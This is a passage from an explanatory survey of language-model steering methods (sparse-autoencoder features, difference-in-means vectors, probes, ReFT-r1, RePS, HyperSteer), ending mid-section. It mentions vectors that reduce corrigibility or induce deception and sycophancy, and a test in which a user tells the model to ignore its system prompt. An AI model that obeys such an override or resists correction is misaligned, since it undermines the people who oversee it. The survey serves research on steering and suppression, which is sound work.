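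The instability depends on the SAEs' design and training. Larger SAEs shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs were more stable than top-k ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported more than 90 per cent overlap. Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so similarities between those SAEs may be weaker evidence of stability than they seem. The 2025 version of their paper attributes the instability to the loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve).

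These figures undermine the idea that an SAE gives a complete list of the features a model uses. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as one useful way among others of dividing up activation space. For someone who wants to steer a model, this means the random seed may determine whether the SAE has a suitable feature for coffee. The figures don't show that the second SAE has lost 58 or 70 per cent of the information, because one-to-one matching would miss a concept that one SAE represents with a single feature and another spreads over three. Most of the tests also used the outputs of MLPs, not the residual stream, although the overlap in the residual stream was even lower in two of the smaller models.

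### Choosing features by what they do

In Wu and colleagues' January 2025 benchmark, SAEs steered worse than a simple difference in means. The researchers tried to improve the SAEs' results by using labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. This greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that this was the wrong way to choose. They gave each feature two scores. Both start by applying the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction, which produces a list of the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score comes from an intervention. They ran the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplified the feature strongly, and looked at the highest-ranked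 token from the list:

P = (1 − r/|V|)·p

output score = P(amplified) − P(unedited)

Here r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, p is its probability and |V| is the vocabulary size. If amplifying the feature makes a listed token the top prediction with a probability of 0.8, the output score is close to 0.8. Computing the score took about 6 seconds per feature on one GPU, so an SAE with 16,000 features would take roughly 27 hours.

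Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

Two examples show why the difference between input and output scores matters for steering. A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on a sentence that began "She saw a", and at high strength the model repeated "school". Another feature, in layer 22, promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a passable sentence about a girl with messy hair.

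The "school" result suggests that the first kind of feature marks the current word for later layers, in this case as "primary", and the model then continues from that word. Features with high scores on both measures behaved similarly. For example, one that favoured "contact" made the model write "lenses". In a wider check, Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur with the feature's top token. This could also explain why the coffee feature produced "beans", although nobody has tested that case.

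Removing features with low output scores improved steering. A strict filter raised the average number of tokens from the feature's list in a 20-token continuation from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether a feature promotes the tokens on its list. The results on Wu and colleagues' benchmark are better evidence, because a language model judges the text against a separate label.

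| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score that Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues' rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues' rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But their own rerun without filtering already showed much of that improvement. Filtering raised the rerun's score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31.

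The rerun used different instructions from the original, a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and a different order of averaging. Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response and then averaged over responses, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the responses before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose two responses have ratings of (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) for concept, instruction and fluency. Each has a harmonic mean of 0, so the first procedure gives 0. The second averages the ratings to (1, 1, 2), whose harmonic mean is 1.2. The second procedure can never give a lower score than the first, so the filtered SAEs have an advantage over the supervised methods, whose scores Arad and colleagues copied from the original paper.

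The filter also removes concepts. Each concept in the benchmark is paired with one SAE feature, and the filter drops the pair from the average if the feature's output score is too low. This helps identify which features steer, but it doesn't help a user whose concept was dropped.

Arad and colleagues steered with one feature at a time. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions resemble a linear probe's direction for the concept often steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding related features that may have split off from the same concept.

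### Ninety autoencoders

This selection would be unnecessary if features that are easy to interpret also steered well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a link in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and took its input from one middle layer. They measured interpretability by how accurately a language model could predict where a feature would be active from the feature's explanation. They measured steering with Wu and colleagues' procedure, using 100 features per SAE.

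Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means no association. Over 4,005 pairs, tau was 0.298, so the two rankings agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs. The association is weak, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.16 to 0.42, excludes zero. Tau was highest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. Among SAEs with 520 or 820 active features, it was slightly negative, but not significantly so.

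Wang and colleagues then selected features by a new measure, the change in token confidence. In the version they preferred, it depends only on the probability of the model's top prediction:

ΔC = −log p_top(amplified) + log p_top(unedited)

If amplifying a feature raises the top probability from 0.5 to 0.9, ΔC is −0.59. They looked for features with a large positive or negative ΔC. The measure reflects only how much amplifying a feature raises or lowers the model's certainty, not which concept the feature represents.

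| Features used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues say that their method improves on the output score by 52.52 per cent. That figure seems to be the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection, as shown in their chart. Dividing the scores in their table gives improvements of 41, 37 and 13 per cent over the output score, or about 30 per cent on average. They also tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which probably raises the scores somewhat.

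After this selection, tau fell to 0.082, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.26). The correlation was negative in a few subgroups, a possibility mentioned in the abstract, but never significantly so. Among top-k SAEs it was clearly positive, at 0.47. Wang and colleagues had reported a slightly negative value, −0.069, in a 2025 preprint, but that was the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection.

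They conclude that for the most effective steering features, interpretability is at best irrelevant. The data don't quite show this, because the interpretability score describes the SAE as a whole and not the features they selected. They show that an SAE whose features are clearer on average doesn't have better top steering features. Within one SAE, the features that steer best may still be easy to interpret. Still, there is little reason to expect that choosing an SAE by its interpretability score will improve steering.

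### Labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen proposed changing the labels instead, by matching SAE features with tags people had already put on texts. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own questions with terms like "baseball".

For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, the feature predicted the tag. They then scored every combination of feature and tag with a calibrated F1:

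F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

c = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a share that the tester assumes for every tag. Using the same π₀ throughout makes scores for common and rare tags comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, c is then about 10, so each false positive counts about ten times. A feature that flags 80 of 100 tagged posts and 20 of 9,900 others has an ordinary F1 of 0.8 but a calibrated F1 of 0.42. Features that are active on few untagged posts therefore tend to score higher under this method.

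They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs. They tuned the method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B with seven of the forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums for a fairer test.

The features from several forums scored about as well as Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen call the work a partial rebuttal of the earlier benchmark, and it shows that some SAE features steer far better than the original scores suggested.

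The comparison with LoRA is uneven. Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts for each model and layer from the SAE's list of labels and required every method to steer towards all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations of features and tags and tested only the best 50. They didn't train LoRA on those tags, but used its average score on Wu and colleagues' concepts. The results suggest that the best-matched SAE features steer about as well as LoRA does on an average concept.

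The new concepts may also have been easier. When Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting with their own labels, its scores clearly improved too, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is simpler to follow than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions. But easier concepts can't fully explain the results, because on the rating for concept presence alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting was much wider with Neuronpedia's labels and mostly closed with the new ones. The new labels seem to describe the features' effects better.

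Jørgensen and Hansen say their method also differed in that they chose a steering strength for each feature and label, while Wu and colleagues used a single strength for all features. They are probably wrong about Wu and colleagues, who state that they selected the strength "independently for every concept" and show in their appendix how the best values were distributed. If Wu and colleagues ran the benchmark as described, choosing strengths individually can't explain the higher scores.

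More surprisingly, leaving out the output score made little difference to the results. Arad and colleagues had concluded that what activates a feature is of little use for predicting how well it steers, yet here labels based on activation worked well by themselves. This may be because the two studies measure activation differently. The input score is based on the single tokens that activate a feature most, so it favours features like the one for "primary". Jørgensen and Hansen measure how much of a post a feature is active on, which favours features that stay active as long as a text is about a subject. Those features may be closer to what a user means by steering towards a topic.

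The method has not yet been shown to work widely. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with publicly available SAEs. The judge also gave some odd ratings. It rated the concept 0 when a feature labelled "cavalry" put a horse into a sentence about a chicken, and again when one labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish.

Their examples also show what counts as success. The model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. The model steered towards China was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended the Forbidden City. That answer scored full marks for the concept but zero overall.

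Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and expect prompting to remain hard to match. They see steering as useful in research, as a causal check on labels. It can reveal when a tag fits a feature only because of some peculiarity of the forum the tag came from. For example, when they used a feature labelled "equipment" to steer advice on eco-friendly holidays, the model wrote about shoes.

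## Learning a direction for a chosen concept: probes and steering vectors

Probes and steering vectors start from a concept the user chooses, such as coffee. The user collects texts with and without the concept, and computes a direction from the model's activations on the two sets. With an SAE, the user can steer towards coffee only if training produced a suitable feature.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

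The simplest version, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) called activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needs only two prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added it to the activations near the start of a new prompt. The model then completed "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, where over 90 per cent of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without the vector.

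"Love" and "Hate" also differ in ways unrelated to sentiment, and a vector from a single pair includes all of those differences. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. (Many later papers cite this work under the name Rimsky.) Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answering "Yes" shows corrigibility, or willingness to accept changes from developers.

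On 50 held-out questions, adding the corrigibility vector to Llama 2 13B Chat raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60.

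The method that most researchers now use has five steps:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Bhalla and colleagues wrote some by hand and had ChatGPT expand them to 200 pairs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used about 50 pairs per behaviour.
2. Record the model's activations. Panickssery and colleagues took them at the answer letter, the only token that differed within a pair. In Bhalla and colleagues' sentences, coffee could come up anywhere, and averaging over all tokens worked much better.
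3. Choose a layer, usually by trying them all on held-out examples. The best for Llama 2 7B Chat was layer 13 of 32. The logit lens can narrow the search: Billa found that steering worked better at layers where the lens could already read the answer, with a correlation of 0.78 over 130 combinations of layer and concept family, or 0.51 after controlling for depth.
4. Compute a direction v from the two sets of activations.
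5. Add it during generation and tune the strength α.

Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one GPU, because the model only has to process the examples. About a hundred pairs of examples may be enough, even for a concept that no vocabulary token or SAE feature matches.

### Three ways to compute the direction

With μ₊ and μ₋ for the average activations on the positive and negative examples, the difference in means is:

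v = μ₊ − μ₋

If the examples come in pairs, this is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the individual pair differences.

A logistic probe turns an activation into a probability that the concept is present:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

With labels y of +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + (λ/2)·||w||²

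The first term is low when the probe classifies examples correctly and confidently. The second penalizes large weights. Activations have so many dimensions that a probe can often separate its training examples perfectly. Without the penalty, the loss would then keep falling as the weights grew, and training would never converge. To steer with a probe, one scales w to length 1 and uses it as v.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction along which data are most spread out. One variant subtracts the negative average from each positive activation, giving dᵢ = xᵢ − μ₋, and picks the unit vector u that maximises

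Σ (u·dᵢ)²

The formula gives the same value for u and −u, so the user takes the sign from the difference in means. Another variant measures how the positive examples vary around their own mean.

Suppose the first dimension represents coffee and the second represents text length, and three examples give differences of (2, 3), (2, −3) and (2, 0). Their average is (2, 0), which lies entirely along the coffee dimension. But PCA picks (0, 1), the length dimension, because the squared differences add up to 18 along that dimension and only 12 along the coffee dimension. PCA works well if the concept is the largest source of variation, but can otherwise miss it entirely.

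Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found that neither PCA nor difference in means was consistently better. On Gemma 2 9B, difference in means had an overall steering score of 0.48 on concepts from Wu and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 0.44 for one PCA variant and 0.53 for the other. On personality traits, the higher-scoring variant did worse than difference in means on Gemma but better on Llama 3.1 8B.

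None of the three formulas has a term for what the model writes after the edit. Supervised dictionaries can include one in their training.

### What else differs between the examples

The main weakness of these methods is that the direction includes every systematic difference between the two sets of texts. Suppose the first dimension represents coffee, the second represents breakfast, and most of the coffee texts are also about breakfast. If the average is (3, 4) for texts with coffee and (1, 0) for texts without, the difference is (2, 4), which contains twice as much breakfast as coffee. Scaling this direction to length 1 and adding it at a strength of 5 raises coffee by 2.2 and breakfast by 4.5. If both sets were equally about breakfast, the averages might be (3, 2) and (1, 2), and the difference would be (2, 0), which contains only coffee.

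Xenos and colleagues created this problem on purpose. They sorted the examples for ten concepts into five groups by topic, then built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single group. They computed each concept's vector as the average for that concept minus the average over all concepts. Vectors from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the planted topic direction, and the overall steering score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306. When they used the topic labels to remove the planted direction, the score recovered to 0.583.

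In practice nobody has labels for every possible confound, so Xenos and colleagues' own method uses examples of other concepts instead. It looks for directions along which the target's activations are large and those of the other concepts are small, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along them. With the skewed set, this vector scored 0.543, and its similarity to the topic was only 0.071. The method can't remove a confound that appears only in the target's examples, because the other examples contain no evidence of it.

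The task itself can also introduce a confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve a model's ability to spot contradictions between sentences. The models' correct answers on these items were almost all "contradiction", and their wrong answers were almost all "entailment". A vector computed from successes and failures therefore mostly captures a preference for one label over the other, and a PCA version had the same fault. Possible remedies include balancing successes and failures within each class and swapping the labels in the prompt.

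High accuracy doesn't rule out such confounds. Bhalla and colleagues' probes classified every training and test example correctly for all ten topics in every model. Yet their probes and steering vectors needed larger edits than the lenses to get a topic into the text, and the results varied by topic. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations in the training data. They didn't test that explanation directly, but their examples are consistent with it. When they steered too strongly towards yoga, the lenses made the models repeat fragments of "yoga", while a steering vector made them repeat "initially" and a probe direction made them repeat "the one and only".

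Errors in the labels are often less harmful. Swapping 30 per cent of the pairs at random changes the average from v to 0.7v − 0.3v = 0.4v, which is shorter but points the same way. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that a vector of the wrong length can steer badly even if it points the right way, and that tuning the length almost entirely fixes this. Tuning doesn't help when the bad examples consistently show some other behaviour, because they turn the vector towards that behaviour.

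### Uneven results across behaviours

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of how reliable steering vectors are, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They found that a vector's effect varied widely between concepts and between inputs for the same concept. For some concepts, spurious biases explained much of the variation. Some vectors also stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

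In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) looked for a way to predict which behaviours will steer well. They tested 50, from punctuation habits to impersonating Marie Curie. For each, they combined 20 questions with five prompts that elicit the behaviour and five that don't, and used the difference in mean activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B as the steering vector. GPT-4.1 rated the steered answers from 0 to 100. The separation between the positive and negative activations had essentially no correlation with the average rating (r = −0.045, p = 0.756).

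This is weaker evidence against predictability than it looks. With 50 data points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24. Bas and Novak also describe the separation in two ways, as a difference in activations and as a difference in how strongly the two sets of texts express the trait. They measured success by the steered rating alone, so a behaviour the model shows without steering can count as a success.

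Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did find predictors of reliable steering, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions and Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the individual pair differences pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated positive from negative activations well. The two results may be compatible, because sets of activations with a large gap between their averages can still overlap. A gap of 4 between sets that each have a spread of 4 leaves a lot of overlap, while a gap of 2 with a spread of 0.5 leaves hardly any. Braun also built vectors from seven styles of prompt, which pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the difficulty often lies in how the model represents the behaviour, and that rewording the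 examples won't fix it.

The type of behaviour mattered a great deal in Bas and Novak's study:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can shift a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. That is plausible, but they tested only one layer of one model, and a different layer might work better for public figures.

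The steering strength, α, also had a large effect. As α increased, ratings for the behaviour rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance only got worse. In the vegan persona example, vectors made from more examples could be used at a higher α before the text became incoherent. Averaging over more examples seems to remove noise that would otherwise grow with α.

### One vector, different inputs

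Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric explanation of why the same vector works on one input and not on another. For each input, they treat the step from its current activation to one that would produce fluent text with the concept as the axis of an imaginary cylinder. This axis differs between inputs, so a steering vector averaged over many examples won't lie exactly along it. The part of the vector along the axis moves the model towards the concept. The effect of the remaining, sideways part depends on its direction around the axis. In some sectors it adds more of the target concept than of everything else, so the concept appears early, while in others it delays or suppresses the concept.

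According to the hypothesis, nobody can reliably work out the good sectors from the step and the steering vector alone. If there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same step. Suppose coffee is (1, 0), morning is (0, 1) and breakfast is (0.6, 0.8). A step of (3, 4) could be 3 units of coffee and 4 of morning, or just 5 units of breakfast.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 concepts on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. If similar steps meant similar sectors, inputs with similar steps should need about the same strength before the concept appears. They found no such relationship (r = −0.034). They also gradually removed the sideways part of each vector. The concept then appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer.

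Both results fit the hypothesis, but both could have other explanations. A correlation near zero could come from noisy measurements. Removing part of a vector makes it shorter, and a shorter vector would be expected to have a weaker effect and do less damage whatever the geometry. More direct evidence comes from vectors optimised for single inputs. The researchers varied the sideways push around these vectors and found that, as the push along the axis grew, the sideways directions that helped and those that hindered stayed much the same.

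### RAPTOR: scoring a probe by its own output

Probes are appealing for steering because they also measure how strongly a concept is present. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a logistic probe, with the penalty λ chosen by accuracy on held-out examples. Across six models and six datasets, the probe classified 86.6 per cent of test examples correctly at the best layer, about 4 points more than difference in means. But its direction was less stable when the researchers repeatedly left out a fifth of the examples. The typical cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90, compared with 0.99 for difference in means.

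RAPTOR's steering strength comes from the probe itself. To push the probe's probability up to 0.9999, its score w·x + b has to reach 9.21, so the required strength is

α = (9.21 − (w·x + b)) / ||w||

If the current score is −1 and w has length 2, α is 5.1. The formula guarantees that the probe's probability reaches the target, whatever the model then writes. Gao, Zhu and colleagues count an edit as successful if the probability reaches the target, so they report a success rate of 1.000 in all eight settings. For example, when they steered towards hate speech, one output was "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

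An appendix to the paper has a more informative test, in which a language model judged continuations of neutral prompts about films. In the 160 cases where every method produced valid text, RAPTOR raised the strength of the target sentiment from 1.74 to 2.88 out of 10, while a rival probing method reached 2.14. The rating for overall steering success rose from 5.61 without steering to 6.05 with RAPTOR. These gains are small, and the test didn't include difference in means. Even when the data has no confounds, a direction can classify well but steer poorly for geometric reasons.

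### Checks for a bad direction

A random vector of the same length makes a good first control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a dot product of about 0.016 in size with any given unit vector, so a random push of strength 10 moves an activation about 0.16 units along the coffee direction. If several random vectors raise the judged score as much as the coffee vector does, the effect isn't specific to the coffee direction. Random vectors also show how much damage a push of that size does in any direction.

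The next check is to use test prompts that differ from the training examples in format as well as content, since many of Tan and colleagues' vectors failed on new prompts. Panickssery and colleagues built their vectors from multiple-choice questions and also tested them on open-ended ones. For probes, related examples shouldn't appear in both the training and test data. On a dataset of factual statements, RAPTOR was 1.94 percentage points more accurate than a more complex method under an ordinary random split. When Gao, Zhu and colleagues kept all statements about the same subject on the same side of the split, the lead shrank to 0.01 points.

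*Probing the Probes* (2025) takes 50 negative examples that a probe wrongly flags and trains a second, deliberately misaligned direction on them. If the two directions are close, the original probe probably responds to something that merely accompanies the concept.

Testing a steering vector on unrelated prompts shows whether it has unintended effects. Turner and colleagues checked that their wedding vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting sentences about weddings without making it worse at others. Panickssery and colleagues gave steered models 570 general-knowledge questions and found little change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* requires a vector to move the behaviour it targets at least 1.5 times as much as any other. A coffee vector that raised the ratings for coffee by 3 points and tea by 2.5 would fail this test.

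## Training a direction both to detect and to steer: supervised dictionaries

A supervised dictionary starts from a list of named concepts, whereas an SAE's features get their labels only after training. Someone writes the list, a language model writes examples of each concept, and training finds one direction per concept. For example, the direction learned from texts about coffee is labeled "coffee". This method can't find concepts that aren't on the list, but a user can add a concept at any time without retraining the other directions.

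Any method that computes a direction from labelled examples can produce the entries of a supervised dictionary. Wu and colleagues released two such dictionaries, one made with difference in means and the other with ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), a method they designed for both detection and steering.

### A list of concepts and a source of examples

The user has to supply a list of concepts and a model that can write good examples. Wu and colleagues took their list from the labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini picked a genre (text, code or maths) and answered 72 instructions of that genre, working the concept into its answers. For the negative examples, the researchers used the same 72 ordinary answers for every concept, taken from the Gemma model they planned to steer. The examples cost about $0.008 per concept, so the data for a dictionary of 16,000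 concepts would cost about $130.

These labels are correct by construction only if the examples have no confounds, and here the two sets also differed in author and often in genre. A classifier that used only word counts, not activations, reached an average AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in generated text, though counting words is also a reasonable way to detect some concepts, such as coffee. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retested many steering methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, they avoided both differences by having one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, answer each instruction twice, once with the concept and once without.

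### ReFT-r1: one vector for both tasks

ReFT-r1 learns a single vector w for each concept. Each token's activation h_i gets a detection score:

a_i = ReLU(h_i·w)

During training, the method takes the mean m of the k highest scores in the text and adds w to every activation in proportion:

h′_i = h_i + m·w

Training chooses w to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(y_t | y_<t, x; h′) + λ·(sum of the scores outside the top k)

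Here x is an instruction and y_t is token t of an answer that contains the concept. The first term falls as the edited model assigns that answer a higher probability. The second term, an L1 penalty, pushes the remaining scores towards zero, so that w responds to only a few tokens.

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), k = 2, and a text has four tokens with activations (3, 1), (1, 3), (0, 0.5) and (1, −1). Their dot products with w are 2.6, 3, 0.4 and −0.2. Negative values become zero, so the scores are 2.6, 3, 0.4 and 0. The mean of the top two scores is 2.8, so steering adds 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.68, 2.24) to every activation. The other two scores sum to 0.4, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04.

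The loss has no explicit term for classifying examples. The vector learns to detect coffee because its detection scores set the size of the push. If w responds to nothing in a text about coffee, m is zero and the edit does nothing. If w responds but pushing along it doesn't make the coffee answer more probable, the first term stays high. The gradient has a part for each task. Leaving the penalty aside, a training step changes w in proportion to

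m·g + (g·w)·h̄

where g is the direction in which shifting all the activations would most increase the answer's probability, and h̄ is the average activation of the top k tokens. The first part turns w towards directions that steer. The second turns it towards the activations it already responds to, as long as pushing along w helps.

This link exists only during training. At test time, Wu and colleagues add w at a strength they choose, because a request for a packing list doesn't mention coffee, so there is nothing to detect. ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as a linear probe, and its overall steering score was more than five times the probe's.

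In a small test with ten concepts, Wu and colleagues found that ReFT-r1's performance levelled off before it had used all 144 examples. But on Gemma 2 9B, Yang and colleagues found that difference in means kept much of its full effect with only a few examples, while ReFT-r1 needed more to approach its full effect.

### A vector trained only on the output

The supervised steering vector (SSV) leaves out the detection score. Training adds w to every activation, h′_i = h_i + w, and minimises only the first term of the loss. In tests by Wu and colleagues, SSV still detected concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.912, but had the worst steering score of all, 0.026 out of 2, which is odd because it was trained only to steer.

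The reason may be how Wu and colleagues scaled SSV. They fixed the length of every other learned direction at 1 but left SSV's free, because they found it hard to steer with at length 1. At test time, they set the strength to a chosen factor times the direction's highest detection score. That score is a dot product with w, so the length of w multiplies the push twice, once through the score and once through the vector being added. Suppose w has length 5 and the largest projection of any activation onto its direction is 10. The highest score is then 50, and a factor of 1 gives a push of length 50 × 5 = 250, although training used a push of length 5. If they applied the same formula to SSV, many of the strengths they tried could have been far too large.

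Later results also suggest that the protocol matters. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of vector on the same concepts, but multiplied it by a randomly chosen strength at each training step. Its average score over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B was 0.65, compared with 0.54 for ReFT-r1. They also tried 72 combinations of settings for each method, so random strengths may not explain the whole improvement. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) learns the strength together with the vector. In the retest by Yang and colleagues, SSV raised the rating for concept presence on Gemma 2 2B by 0.71, slightly more than ReFT-r1's 0.68, but it reduced relevance and fluency more.

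Later vectors trained only on the output have steered at least as well as jointly trained ones, which counts against Wu and colleagues' suggestion that learning detection and steering jointly might be the key to progress. Training a vector to steer also seems to produce a usable detector, while training one to detect doesn't reliably produce a direction that steers. However, the detection AUROC of 0.912 is for the original SSVs, not the improved ones.

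### RePS: learning from preferences

A language-modelling loss trains a vector to imitate answers that contain the concept, without comparing them with ordinary answers. Wu, Yu and colleagues added that comparison in reference-free preference steering (RePS). Each training example has an instruction, an ordinary answer y and an answer y_c that contains the concept. The loss favours y_c when the vector is added and y when its direction is removed:

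Δ₊ = β₊·L(y_c) − L(y), with αw added

Δ₋ = β₋·L(y) − L(y_c), with w removed

loss = −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋)

L is the average log probability per token, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The weight β₊ is at least 1 and grows as y_c becomes less likely relative to y under the unedited model. β₋ grows as y_c becomes more likely relative to y, and is usually 1. To remove the direction, the method subtracts the activation's projection onto w if that projection is positive. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 and becomes (1.44, −1.08), which is at right angles to w. Removal works only if w matches how the model represents the concept, so RePS training also depends partly on how well w detects the concept.

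An earlier preference method, BiPO, keeps the edited model close to the original. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this is a poor fit for steering, because the original model is very unlikely to give an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. In their tests, BiPO's vectors scored only about 0.2.

Vectors trained with RePS, a preference loss, averaged 0.72 on the two Gemma 2 models, compared with 0.65 for vectors trained with the language-modelling loss and 0.89 for prompting. On the newer and larger Gemma 3 27B, the three scores were 1.27, 1.23 and 1.55, so RePS scored only slightly higher than the language-modelling loss, and prompting still scored clearly higher than both.

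The better argument for RePS is that it suppresses behavior more reliably than prompting when a user attacks the system prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to stop models from following 20 rules, such as including a telephone number, while the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, a RePS vector scored 0.73, and a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.28. Without an attack, prompting was better than RePS at suppression as well.

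### From a description to an edit

All these methods need new examples and a new training run for each concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network to produce the vector from a description, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". This network starts as a shortened copy of the model it will steer and was trained on about 16,000 descriptions with 72 examples each. A user can then steer towards a new concept by describing it. In the best version, the network also takes in the model's activations on the current prompt, so "coffee" can produce different vectors for a poem and a packing list.

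Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced the vector with a series of small steps. Their method, FLAS, has a network v that computes each step from the current activation h_k, the time t_k and the description c:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N)·v(h_k, t_k, c)

N is the number of steps, usually 3, and T sets the strength. If v always gave the same vector δ, the steps would add up to T·δ, which is an ordinary steering vector. Because v depends on the activation, the path can curve, and it can differ from token to token. On unseen concepts in Gemma 2 2B, a single step scored 0.837 and three steps scored 1.015.

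These are overall steering scores at layer 20, with prompting for comparison:

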